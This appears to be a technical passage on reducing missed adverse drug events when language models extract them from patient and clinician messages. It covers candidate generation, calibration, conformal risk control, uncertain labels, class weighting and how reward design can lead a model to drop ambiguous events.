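A form with fixed fields helps a little, because the system can give a blank field a confidence score. In *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026) extracted 52 measurements from each heart MRI report, with "null" for any that the report lacked. Each field's confidence was the average of its scores for medical plausibility, agreement across three runs, and arithmetic consistency with the other values.

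Two nulls count as full agreement, so if the model overlooks a measurement three times, the agreement score is 1. If the other two scores take their default value of 0.7, the average is 0.8, and the field passes the 0.7 cut-off for human review. Omissions made up 15 of the final model's 40 errors on the test reports.

The scores did separate good values from bad ones. In a sample of 100 values below 0.7, 42% were wrong, compared with 1% in a sample of 100 above it. But low scores were rare, and when Yu and colleagues prepared their training data they reviewed fewer than 1% of the values. Suppose exactly 1% of 10,000 values fall below the cut-off. Reviewers would then find about 42 errors there, and about 99 errors would remain among the values that nobody checks. (One error in a sample of 100 is a very rough basis for that second number.)

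### Generating candidates first

The system should first collect everything that could matter, without regard for precision, and then score each candidate.

1. Split the message into short passages, so that every word belongs to one of them.
2. Collect candidates from several sources and keep them all. These could be a model told to list anything related to health, the same model with a differently worded prompt, a dictionary that includes everyday terms, and the checklist of required facts.
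3. If a passage still has no candidate, create one called "possible unrecognised event".
4. Ask the same question about every candidate, such as "Would a careful reader count this as an adverse event?", and use the token probability of "yes" as the raw score.
5. Correct the scores against labelled examples, compare them with the thresholds, and keep the rejected candidates on file.

The third step matters most for omissions because it gives every passage a score. The scoring model can still be wrong, but the file records each score, so somebody can find the error.

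Work on form-filling and prompts gives some support for the second step. The most basic system that Sommer and colleagues tested missed very little but filled in far too much, so its output is terrible as a finished form but quite good as a list of candidates. Murin worded one task three ways, and the results often differed on whether a note contained an item at all, so combining them would recover items that a single wording missed.

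Candidate generation limits the accuracy and recall that later steps can reach. Under the general rule for selective prediction given by Jiang and colleagues, a model that is right on a share *p* of all cases and answers only a share *c* of them can't exceed an accuracy of *p*/*c* on the cases it answers. Eight small models in their study named the correct ultra-rare disease at most 4.6% of the time, so even a perfect confidence score that selected the best 10% of cases would reach at most 46% accuracy. Recall is limited in a similar way. If the candidate list contains 97% of the real events and the scoring step keeps 98% of those, overall recall is about 95%, and no threshold can raise it above 97%.

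The system also has to combine passage scores into a score for the message. If three unrelated candidates each have a 0.5% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is about 1.5%, which is above the discard threshold even though each candidate is below it. If all three refer to the same doubtful event, the chance is still about 0.5%. The simplest solution is to score the whole message as well, and to flag it if either that score or the combined score is above 1%.

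Filters that run before this step need particular care. Another safeguard from Hakim and colleagues converts each incoming document into a list of numbers and measures its distance from known case reports. It separated genuine reports from 25 other documents, more than half of them Wikipedia articles, with an AUC of 0.80. They suggest a company could use this distance to flag unusual documents or discard them automatically. Automatic discarding could lose reports like the early ones about practolol.

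### Is there an event, and which one is it?

Once the candidates have scores, the system has two decisions to make about a message, and they need different numbers. It has to decide whether there is an event at all, and then which event it is. Here are invented scores for two messages, treating the readings as mutually exclusive:

| Message | Seizure | Faint or dizziness | Margin | Any event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
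| "may have had a fit last week, though the GP thought she fainted" | 49% | 47% | 2 points | 96% |
| "Is it safe to drive on Drug A after a funny turn?" | 3% | 7% | 4 points | 10% |

The first message has the smaller margin, so a system that discards messages with small margins would drop the one that almost certainly describes an event. Whether to discard a message should depend on the total, because the margin only indicates whether the top label is safe to use.

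Jiang and colleagues found the same split in real systems. In a search for scientific abstracts relevant to a claim, the margin was better than the raw score at showing whether the top result was right (AUC 0.836 versus 0.764). But when the researchers removed relevant abstracts so that some claims had no right answer, the margin was the worst of three signals for detecting whether any relevant abstract remained.

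They got similar results when matching disease names in text to entries in a medical dictionary, a normal step in extraction. With a standard matching model, the margin was worse than the raw score at recognising names that had no entry. They also prove that nobody can tell from the scores alone which signal will better pick out right answers, so a team has to compare the two signals on labelled examples.

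### Three ways to grade the scores

Suppose a model scores eight candidates, and a reviewer then establishes which are real:

| Candidate | Probability | Real? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.90 | Yes | 0.0100 |
| C | 0.80 | No | 0.6400 |
| D | 0.60 | Yes | 0.1600 |
| E | 0.30 | No | 0.0900 |
| F | 0.20 | No | 0.0400 |
| G | 0.10 | No | 0.0100 |
| H | 0.05 | Yes | 0.9025 |

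**Calibration error** is the average gap between the model's probabilities and the actual results, measured across groups of candidates. The four candidates above 0.5 have an average probability of 81.25%, and 75% of them are real, a gap of 6.25 percentage points. The four below 0.5 average 16.25%, and 25% are real, a gap of 8.75 points. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives a calibration error of 7.5 points. This figure depends partly on where the group boundaries are.

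**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting a real event as 1 and anything else as 0. The model's score is 0.23. A perfect model would score 0, and one that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The score depends on how well a model separates real events from false ones as well as on its calibration.

**The risk-coverage curve** plots the error rate among the cases the model decides (risk) against the share of cases it decides (coverage), with the most confident decisions included first. If a probability above 0.5 counts as a "yes" and one below it as a "no", the model's confidence in a "no" is one minus the probability. Its most confident decisions are then A and H, both at 95%.

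| Coverage | Candidates decided | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A, H | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | A, H, B, G | 1 | 25% |
| 75% | A, H, B, G, C, F | 2 | 33% |
| 100% | All eight | 2 | 25% |

A useful model's error rate falls as coverage falls. This model's error rate is highest on the most confident quarter of its predictions, because it classifies H as a non-event with high confidence. Letting the model abstain more often doesn't help find this omission.

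Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) found a similar problem with real patients in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*. They tested a range of models that identify medical conditions from intensive-care data, which is classification, not extraction. Letting the models defer uncertain cases could make performance substantially worse, even when their standard scores were strong. The models often assigned low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to incorrect ones, especially for conditions with few examples.

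A standard risk-coverage curve also counts omissions and false alarms equally. A better plot for drug safety weights errors by the harm they cause or shows omissions separately.

### How a good average hides errors near 0.01

Return to the inbox of 10,000 messages, and compare two models that give out exactly the same probabilities but differ in how those probabilities turn out:

| Probability | Messages | Events predicted | Events found, model 1 | Events found, model 2 |
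|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 (discarded) | 8,500 | 9 | 9 | 40 |
| 0.01 to 0.5 (flagged) | 1,350 | 81 | 81 | 50 |
| Above 0.5 (accepted) | 150 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Calibration error | | | 0 | 0.62 points |
| Total cost | | | 2,330 | 5,430 |

Model 2 omits 40 events instead of 9, which more than doubles the total cost at 100 per miss. Its calibration error is still only 0.62 points, which would look very good in a paper, because the measure divides the 31 extra omissions by 10,000 messages.

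The Brier score is no more sensitive. A real event adds 0.998 to the sum of squared errors if the model gives it a probability of 0.1%, and 0.960 if the model gives it 2%. Yet the system discards the event in the first case and sends it to a person in the second.

Perfect calibration isn't enough, either. A model that gave every message a 2% chance would have a calibration error of zero and a seemingly good Brier score of 0.0196. But it would flag all 10,000 messages because it can't distinguish between them.

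It is therefore worth checking calibration in narrow groups around the threshold, such as 0.1% to 0.5%, 0.5% to 1% and 1% to 2%. The common practice of using ten equal groups puts everything from 0% to 10% together. Narrow groups need a lot of labelled messages, however. If 100 messages each have a 2% chance of being real, there is still a 13% chance that none of them is, and the team could wrongly conclude that they are safe to discard. (Putting a firm limit on the miss rate takes further statistics.)

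### Groups that do worse

An average can also hide a group of people. Jiang and colleagues credit Jones and colleagues (2021) with documenting that selective prediction doesn't serve every group equally. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A model processes 900 letters from doctors and 100 messages from patients, then defers the 300 items it is least sure of:

| Source | Errors before deferring | Errors among items it still decides |
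|---|---|---|
| Doctors' letters | 45 of 900 (5%) | 10 of 650 (1.5%) |
| Patients' messages | 20 of 100 (20%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Both | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) | 22 of 700 (3.1%) |

The overall error rate has halved, but the rate for patients has gone up. The model's confidence was a reliable guide to its accuracy only on text written by doctors.

Jiang and colleagues found that their ranking tool put patients with short records at a disadvantage. It endorsed its first diagnosis only when the margin was large enough, and the margin grew with the number of findings. The tool endorsed no diagnosis for the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings, but endorsed one for 24.6% of patients with more than fifteen. Yet it was not much less accurate for the patients with short records, diagnosing 19.4% of them correctly, compared with 24.0% of those with eight to eleven findings.

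Patients' messages to a drug company are often short too. Sending a short message with a middling score to a reviewer loses only a little time, but if the score falls below 0.01 because the message contains so little text, the company may never see it. A team could guard against this by using a lower discard threshold for very short messages, or by reviewing all of them if there aren't too many.

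Rare events have a related problem. When Vazhentsev and colleagues let their model reject individual diagnosis codes instead of whole records, the F1 score improved at first, then dropped sharply as the model rejected more. They explain that the probabilities for individual codes were poorly calibrated, so a single threshold rejected too many correct codes of some kinds. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of uncertainty scores on clinical questions also depends on the medical specialty and the type of question.

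A drug safety team should check recall separately for each type of sender, language, message length and kind of event, as far as the data allow. The rarest events will have too few cases for this. If the labelled data contain three cases of a reaction and the model gives all three a high score, a model that misses a third of such cases would still score all three highly about 30% of the time. When a rare event would also be serious, it makes more sense to send every candidate to a person than to rely on a score the team can't check.

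## Setting a limit on the miss rate

A discard threshold of 0.01 is reliable only if the model's probabilities near 0.01 are accurate, and they often aren't. The team can set a threshold without accurate probabilities by collecting real events that people have labelled, checking how the model scored them, and choosing a threshold that few of them fall below. With a small correction for sample size, this keeps the expected miss rate on future events under a chosen limit, as long as those events resemble the labelled ones.

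### Conformal prediction

The method comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. A conformal system gives a set of answers with a stated chance, such as 90%, of including the right one. It uses a calibration set of labelled cases that the model didn't learn from. For each case, it measures how poorly the right answer fitted the model's prediction, then finds the level of misfit that about 90% of the cases stay within. For a new case, it returns every answer within that level. It might return both "seizure" and "fainting" for Mum's episode, while a clearer message would get a single label.

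*ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* tried this as an aid to human coders. Its system has a 10% error limit and offers them a set of possible codes for each death certificate instead of a single code.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any bounded loss that can't rise as the system becomes more cautious. The share of real events the system misses is such a loss, because lowering the discard threshold never adds a miss.

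### Choosing the threshold

Let λ stand for the system's caution, defined as 1 minus the discard threshold, so that a higher λ means more flags.

1. Collect n real events that the model didn't train on, and have the model score them.
2. For each value of λ, work out R(λ), the share of the n events that the system would miss.
3. Choose the smallest λ that satisfies this condition:

n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

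Here α is the limit and B is the largest possible loss on one case, which is 1 if a miss counts as 1 and a catch counts as 0. If no λ satisfies the condition, the system uses its most cautious setting.

Suppose the team has 200 labelled events and wants a 5% limit. If a threshold misses m of them, the condition becomes (m + 1)/201 ≤ 0.05, so m can be at most 9. The team therefore sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. Ten misses would be exactly 5% of the sample, but the expected miss rate on new events would be 11/201, or about 5.5%.

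This works because the next real event, if it comes from the same source as the 200, is equally likely to have any rank among the 201. The system misses it only if it is one of the ten lowest, which has a chance of 10/201, or 4.98%. Ties can only lower this chance. The result depends only on the order of the scores, so if the model's probabilities were all ten times too low, the threshold would be ten times lower too, and the system would flag the same messages.

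The general proof is similar. The loss on the next case is unknown, so the formula uses its largest possible value, B. This makes the threshold at least as cautious as the one the team would choose if it knew all n + 1 losses. Under the threshold chosen with full knowledge, the expected loss on the next case is the average of the n + 1 losses, which is within the limit.

Both arguments require exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could have come in any order with equal probability.

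The calibration set must contain only real events. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) makes the same point about limiting missed hallucinations. If the team averaged over all 10,000 messages in the hypothetical inbox, a system that discarded everything would miss every event but have a loss of only 2%, which is within the 5% limit.

### An average or a confidence level

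Conformal risk control limits the average miss rate over all possible calibration sets, so any one set can still give a threshold whose miss rate is above the limit. With 200 calibration events and a 5% limit, there is about a 45% chance that the threshold's true miss rate is above 5%. The excess is usually small, because the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points across calibration sets.

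*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a stronger guarantee, which is that the true miss rate is under the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The remaining 5% is the chance of a bad calibration set, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes it.

In the simplest version, the team lists candidate thresholds from most to least cautious before looking at the calibration data. For each one in turn, it tests the hypothesis that the miss rate is above the limit. It stops at the first threshold where it can't reject that hypothesis, and may use any earlier one.

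To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the model can miss at most 4 of 200 events at the chosen threshold, instead of 9. If the true miss rate were 5%, a sample of 200 would contain 4 or fewer misses 2.6% of the time, but 5 or fewer 6.2% of the time, which exceeds the 5% chance of error that 95% confidence allows.

Each promise also has a smallest usable sample, at which the threshold can't miss any of the labelled events:

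| Limit | Events needed, average | Events needed, 95% confidence | Messages to read for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 950 or 2,950 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 4,950 or 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 49,950 or 149,750 |

The last column assumes that 2% of messages describe a real event, as in the invented inbox. The team has to read all the messages, flagged or not, because a sample of only flagged messages would leave out the events the system tends to miss. Verifying a 0.1% limit with 95% confidence would therefore take about 15 months of messages.

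Learn then Test can also set several thresholds together, which the 2022 method can't. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the on-average guarantee to several thresholds. Setting them together matters whenever a system has more than one filter, because a filter added after calibration can discard events that the first threshold kept.

### Results on clinical text

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used Learn then Test to find omissions in summaries of medical text. A small version of GPT-5 scored every sentence in the source for importance and for whether the summary covered it. The system then showed reviewers the sentences that seemed both important and missing. The limit was 15% with 95% confidence, and the full GPT-5 supplied the calibration labels. These are averages over 100 random splits of the data:

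| Source text | Miss rate, averaged over documents | Share of all omissions missed | Documents with a missed omission | Source sentences shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.0% | 9.6% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| Doctor-patient conversations | 5.7% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 29.3% |
| Research articles | 7.4% | 7.9% | 55.9% | 72.2% |
| Discharge records | 9.1% | 9.1% | 93.6% | 65.7% |
| Hospital notes | 10.4% | 10.5% | 63.0% | 62.0% |

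The system met its limit on all five collections. But the 2.0% for radiology reports makes the system look better than it is, because a document with no omissions counts as having a miss rate of zero. A drug safety team would care more about the third column. Most of the longer documents still had at least one omission that the system didn't show.

The system also flagged 62% of the sentences in the full collection of hospital notes for reviewers. In a sample of those notes, GPT-5 labelled about 15% of source sentences as omissions, so most of the flags were probably false alarms.

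When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance score and then added an uncalibrated filter for coverage, the miss rate rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, above the limit on every collection.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) studies extraction itself but limits the false discovery rate, the share of accepted items that are wrong. On 100 chest X-ray reports with a 10% limit, 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's extractions and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's went to human review. Precision on the test data was 0.870 and 0.876, respectively, below the intended 0.90. This may be partly because the formula has no correction for sample size.

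Both models sent every "uncertain" observation to review, including phrases such as "cannot exclude". Review is the right place for "may have had a fit", but a system that deleted rejected items instead of sending them for review would lose every hedged event. The limit also did not reduce omissions. GPT-4.1 had already missed 14% of the labelled items before any threshold was applied, and Llama 4 Maverick had missed 18%.

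### Groups within the average

The guaranteed miss rate is an average over future events like those in the calibration set. It doesn't apply separately to each patient, medicine or type of sender. Suppose 160 of the 200 labelled events came from health professionals and 40 from patients, and the threshold misses one event from the professionals and eight from the patients. The total of nine meets the 5% limit, but the system misses 20% of the events that patients report.

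Published results show the same pattern. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated a standard method on questions about inventions and landmarks together, and the method met its target overall but not within each category. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, which used intensive care notes, the prediction sets contained the right answer more than 90% of the time overall but fell notably short for patients who survived.

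The team can calibrate each group separately, or calculate a threshold for each group and apply the most cautious one to all of them. Either way, every group needs at least 19 labelled events for a 5% limit. A reaction that appears twice a year would take more than nine years to reach that number, so the team would have to flag every possible case of it.

### New medicines and new channels

Exchangeability fails when the company launches a medicine or opens a chat service, because the new messages differ from the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022) give an upper limit on how much the expected loss can then rise. The limit is the sum of the differences between each calibration case's distribution and the new case's, with each difference measured on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 calibration cases, a difference of 0.005 for each adds up to 1, and the limit no longer rules out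 the system missing everything.

If only the mix of senders changes, the team can reweight the calibration events. For example, if the patients' share of real events doubles from 20% to 40%, each calibration event sent by a patient counts twice as much. This works only if the events within each group still look the same, and reweighting can't supply examples of a reaction that nobody has reported yet.

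Thresholds set on one dataset have had mixed results on new data. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, moved thresholds between general-purpose datasets, and the error rate exceeded a 10% limit in 14 of 16 runs. The models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time on the new data, so the limit would have been hard to meet with any threshold. Bedi and colleagues moved omission thresholds between their five collections, and the miss rate exceeded 15% in only one of 20 cases, where it was 15.5%. Their thresholds were so cautious that the miss rate could usually rise on new data without exceeding the limit.

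Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't help in Kotte's test, which still had 14 failures at every speed of adjustment. A monitor that was also given the correct answers for the outputs it had withheld had no failures. For the inbox, the equivalent is having people read discarded messages.

The safest option is to have a person read every message from a new channel until there are enough real events to recalibrate. If the channel brings in 500 messages a month and 2% are real events, collecting 19 events takes about two months and 80 hours of reading.

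### Labels that miss the same events

The calibration set excludes any event the labellers overlooked. Suppose there were really 220 events, and the labellers missed 20 vague ones that the model also scored below the threshold. The system then misses 29 of 220, or 13%, although the calculated limit is still 5%.

Random labelling errors are less dangerous than errors that the labeller and the model share. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) found that random errors usually make the method more cautious than necessary, although *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) shows that they can push the error rate in either direction. Bedi and colleagues tested the effect of shared errors on the part of their system that flags unsupported sentences, which also had a 15% limit. When they removed labels from errors that the scoring model tended to overlook, the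 share of discharge summaries with an unflagged error rose from 12.8% to 27.1%.

People also disagree about what counts as an omission. On 15 conversations, the miss rate was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by another's.

Two people should therefore label the calibration messages independently, without seeing the model's scores, and a third should settle disagreements. At five minutes a message, a second reading of 10,000 messages adds about 833 hours. Labelling with a model is far cheaper but more likely to repeat the scoring model's mistakes.

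### Events that were never candidates

An event that the model never proposes has no score, so the team could easily leave it out of the calibration set by accident. The team should include it and count it as a miss at every threshold. If the model never proposed 6 of the 200 labelled events, the threshold can exclude only 3 more. If it never proposed 12, no threshold can meet the 5% limit.

In that case the team has to improve the candidate step, for instance by scoring every passage, as Bedi and colleagues did with every sentence. They estimated that this cost 0.3 to 87 cents per document, including the summary. Handling the additional flags would probably cost more than the computing.

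### Meeting the limit by flagging nearly everything

A limit on the miss rate doesn't show whether the model is useful, because a system that sends every message to a person has a miss rate of zero. In the invented inbox, a model with perfect scores could meet the 5% limit by flagging only 191 messages, leaving the 9 misses that the formula allows. Any flags beyond those 191 occur because the model can't fully separate real events from the rest.

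The badly calibrated model put 40 of the 200 real events below 0.01, so it needs a lower threshold to miss only 9. If those 40 were spread evenly through the 8,500 messages it had discarded, the system would have to flag about 6,600 more of them. The company would then have to read roughly 8,100 of its 10,000 messages to stay within the limit.

A larger calibration set helps somewhat, because a small one forces a more cautious threshold. On hospital notes, Bedi and colleagues' system showed an average of 99 sentences per document when calibrated on 25 documents, 79 with 100 documents and 71 with 350. Better scores can help too. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) built the miss limit into the training of a model that outlines tumours in images, and cut the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average. This method requires a model the company can retrain, and the result may not carry over to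 text.

If neither is enough, the team has to weigh the limit against the harm of a miss. Those 6,600 extra reviews would recover 31 events, about 212 reviews per event. That is too many if the team would accept at most 100 reviews to prevent a miss, but well worth it if the team would accept 1,000 for a serious, unlisted event.

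## Training a model to flag rather than drop

If a model is poor at telling real events from irrelevant text, the company ends up reviewing most of its inbox to stay within any limit on omissions. Changing how the model behaves can reduce that work, and the easiest changes need no training.

### Instructions and worked examples

Telling a model to be careful does very little, as the form-filling tests showed. Instructions should describe what to write when the text is doubtful. For the drug company's inbox, they might read:

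> List every passage that could describe a health event, including doubtful and denied ones. If the text allows two readings, record both. Use "cannot tell" when the text does not settle the matter, and quote the words that cause the doubt. Do not judge whether the medicine was responsible.

A few worked examples show the model when to flag a passage as ambiguous. They should include clear statements too, or the model may learn to flag everything.

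| Text | Record |
|---|---|
| "She may have had a fit" | Seizure, possible; flag |
| "The hospital confirmed it was a fit" | Seizure, present; accept |
| "She was fit and well until March" | No seizure |
| "Is it safe to drive after a funny turn?" | Cannot tell whether it happened; flag |

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave models a system prompt (standing instructions given before each question) describing when they shouldn't answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little loss of precision. The researchers doubt that the prompt fixes the models' underlying trouble with uncertainty.

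Prompting has improved confidence scores less than training has. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model trained only to give correct answers and asked it to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas training for calibration reduced the error to 0.03.

Instructions can also keep a model from changing or dropping ambiguous words when it tidies up text. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* (2026), a team in Manitoba had a small Mistral model rewrite doctors' notes under standard headings before other models searched them, and told it to leave ambiguous terms as written. The team checked 12 rewrites and found no invented drugs or symptoms, but it doesn't report looking for missing ones. The rewrites were also much longer than the original notes. About 26% exceeded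 the 512-token limit of two of the search models, compared with 0.8% of the originals, so those two models may not have received the ends of many notes.

### Labelling doubtful passages

If the labels leave out doubtful passages, the model will learn to drop them. The annotation guidelines should therefore have annotators decide separately whether a careful reader would capture a passage and what its assertion status is. For "may have had a fit", the answers are "yes" and "possible".

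The guidelines should also leave out the question of cause. Annotators in the Manitoba study had to judge whether a drug caused the symptoms, and their instructions gave the example of symptoms that match a known side effect. Labels based on such judgments could bias the model towards familiar reactions.

Annotators will still disagree, and the usual ways of settling disagreements hide which passages were doubtful. The two annotators in Manitoba, both pharmacy students, read the notes together and agreed on how to label the ambiguous ones. This made the labels consistent, but the team could not measure how often two independent readers would have disagreed.

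Majority voting can do more damage. Suppose one careful reader in ten would count "Is it safe to drive on Drug A after a funny turn?" as an event, and the training data contain many messages like it. The average label for these messages depends on how the team combines the votes:

| Labelling method | Average label |
|---|---|
| One annotator | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.9% |
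| Share of five who say "event" | 10% |

When each label is the majority vote of five annotators, a model that learns its labels perfectly gives these messages a probability of 0.9%, just below the 1% discard threshold. By adding annotators, the company has trained the model to drop messages it should flag.

A soft label avoids this by using the share of annotators as the target. If that share is s and the model's probability is p, the usual training loss is

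−s × ln(p) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals s. This is also the probability that the cost thresholds need.

Soft labels are sensitive to annotators' careless errors, though. If each annotator wrongly marks 2% of clearly irrelevant messages, the model will learn to assign all such messages about a 2% probability of being relevant, and the system will flag them all. Reviewing each message that only one annotator marked can separate these errors from genuine alternative readings.

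### CheXpert and the "uncertain" label

The classic comparison of ways to train on doubtful labels comes from *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which released 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A rule-based program read the radiologists' reports and labelled 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain, and left blank any the report didn't mention. "Uncertain" was a common label, and for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was almost twice as common as "positive".

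They then trained image models under five policies for the uncertain labels. The self-training policy replaced each uncertain label with a probability from a model trained on the certain labels, so these soft labels came from software instead of people. The table gives the AUC on 200 studies that three radiologists had labelled.

| Policy for "uncertain" | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | Enlarged heart | Consolidation | Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | Effusion (fluid around the lungs) |
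|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.928 |
| Count as negative | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Count as positive | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.899 | 0.941 | 0.934 |
| Self-training | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.932 |
| Separate third class | 0.821 | 0.854 | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.936 |

The gap between the best and worst policies was statistically significant only for atelectasis and enlarged heart. Irvin and colleagues suggest that hedging words mean different things for different findings. Radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" probably think it is there, so counting it as positive works well. The uncertain cases of enlarged heart were mostly borderline, and a separate class suited them better. Reports often said "atelectasis versus consolidation", which produced two uncertain labels, and the reviewing radiologists often decided that it was atelectasis.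 (The paper also says that counting uncertain labels as negative worked best for consolidation, but its own table puts three other policies ahead.)

"A fit, though the GP thought she fainted" and "atelectasis versus consolidation" both give two possible diagnoses. A drug safety team should find out how often each kind of doubtful report turns out to be real before deciding how to label such reports. Labelling them all as negative is the riskiest default because it trains the model to drop them.

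Even the three-class model left out the uncertain class at test time and gave only the probability of "positive" relative to "negative". A model meant to flag doubtful cases should keep the uncertain class in its output.

Later work kept using these labels. *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) built a model around them, and *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) still starts from the original policies. *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) calls CheXpert the first dataset its authors know of with both accuracy and uncertainty annotations. It also describes a 2022 database with annotations from more than ten ophthalmologists, which is closer to the soft labels described above.

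### Weighting the loss

Another way to discourage omissions is to make them count for more during training. Let y be 1 for a real event and 0 otherwise, and let w be the extra weight on real events. The loss for one message becomes

−w × y × ln(a) − (1 − y) × ln(1 − a)

where a is the model's score. For a message whose true probability is p, the average loss is smallest when

a / (1 − a) = w × p / (1 − p)

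So the weight multiplies the odds, and the score is no longer a probability. With a weight of 99, the effect is large:

| True probability | Weighted score | Action with the thresholds of 1% and 50% | Action it should take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | Flag | Discard |
| 10% | 92% | Accept unread | Flag |

The system applies the penalty for a miss twice, once in the weight and again in the threshold. It would accept the funny-turn message as an event without review and flag almost anything with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of being real.

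Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, give the correction, which in this notation is

p = a / (a + w × (1 − a))

In one study, models were trained to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays under three weightings. The scores were calibrated only when pneumonia was given no extra weight. The heavier weightings distorted the scores almost exactly as the theory predicts, and the formula restored calibration without changing the ranking of the cases.

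Changing the mix of training examples has a similar effect. About a third of the notes in the Manitoba study contained an adverse drug event, because the team had selected notes likely to have one. If a company trained a model on a similar mix and used it on an inbox where 2% of messages are real, the model's predicted odds that a message is real would be about 24 times too high. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that rebalancing the data left F1 flat or slightly higher but distorted the predicted probabilities, most when events were rarest. One recalibration step on held-out data corrected the probabilities. The models were ensembles of decision trees, so the size of the effect may differ for language models.

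It isn't clear that weighting helps much. A weighted model had the highest recall in Manitoba, 76.3%, but a language model with no training on the task reached 76.1%, with lower precision. The study doesn't compare the weighted model with an unweighted version of it. Applying the costs only after training, as Elkan advises, is simpler and lets the company change them without retraining.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring leads to omissions

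All the methods so far train the model on fixed labels. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several outputs for the same message, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. The scoring rule therefore shapes how the model handles ambiguous text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model never gains by abstaining when answers are scored only as right or wrong. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that this scoring is why models keep inventing facts after training that should have stopped it.

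When events are rare in an inbox, the same rule mostly encourages omissions. "No event" is the right answer to the funny-turn message nine times in ten, so it earns 0.9 points on average. "Event" earns 0.1 and a flag earns nothing, so the model scores highest by dropping the message.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

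p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A target of 75% means a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a target of 67%.)

This helps with exam questions, but it penalises omissions and false alarms equally, and drug safety needs a separate penalty for each. With a penalty of 3, a model that drops the funny-turn message still scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, more than the zero it would get for flagging it. The target would have to be 99% to make the model flag everything with at least a 1% chance of being real, but the model would then also need to be 99% sure before it recorded an event without review.

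### A reward table for the possible seizure

This example uses the earlier estimate that Mum's episode has a 49% chance of being a seizure, and the same penalties as before: 100 for a miss, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. "Drop" means the model leaves out the seizure and records only the faint. Each pair of numbers gives the reward if the episode was a seizure, then the reward if it wasn't.

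| Action | Right-or-wrong reward | Average | Cost-based reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record as a seizure | 1 or 0 | 0.49 | 0 or −2 | −1.02 |
| Flag | 0 or 0 | 0 | −1 or −1 | −1 |
| Drop | 0 or 1 | 0.51 | −100 or 0 | −49 |

Right-or-wrong scoring slightly favours dropping the seizure, while the cost-based reward favours flagging it and makes dropping it by far the worst choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses a related design in simulated cases, where an agent receives a small penalty for requesting missing findings before it commits to a clinical action.

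The training method can erase the differences in size between these penalties. GRPO, a common method, takes a group of outputs for one message, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose seven of eight outputs flag the funny-turn message and one drops it. If the event was real, the output that dropped it gets an adjusted score of −2.65, whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. If there was no event, it gets +2.65 for avoiding a review. Since there is no event nine times in ten, the model learns to drop such messages, regardless of the penalties in the table.

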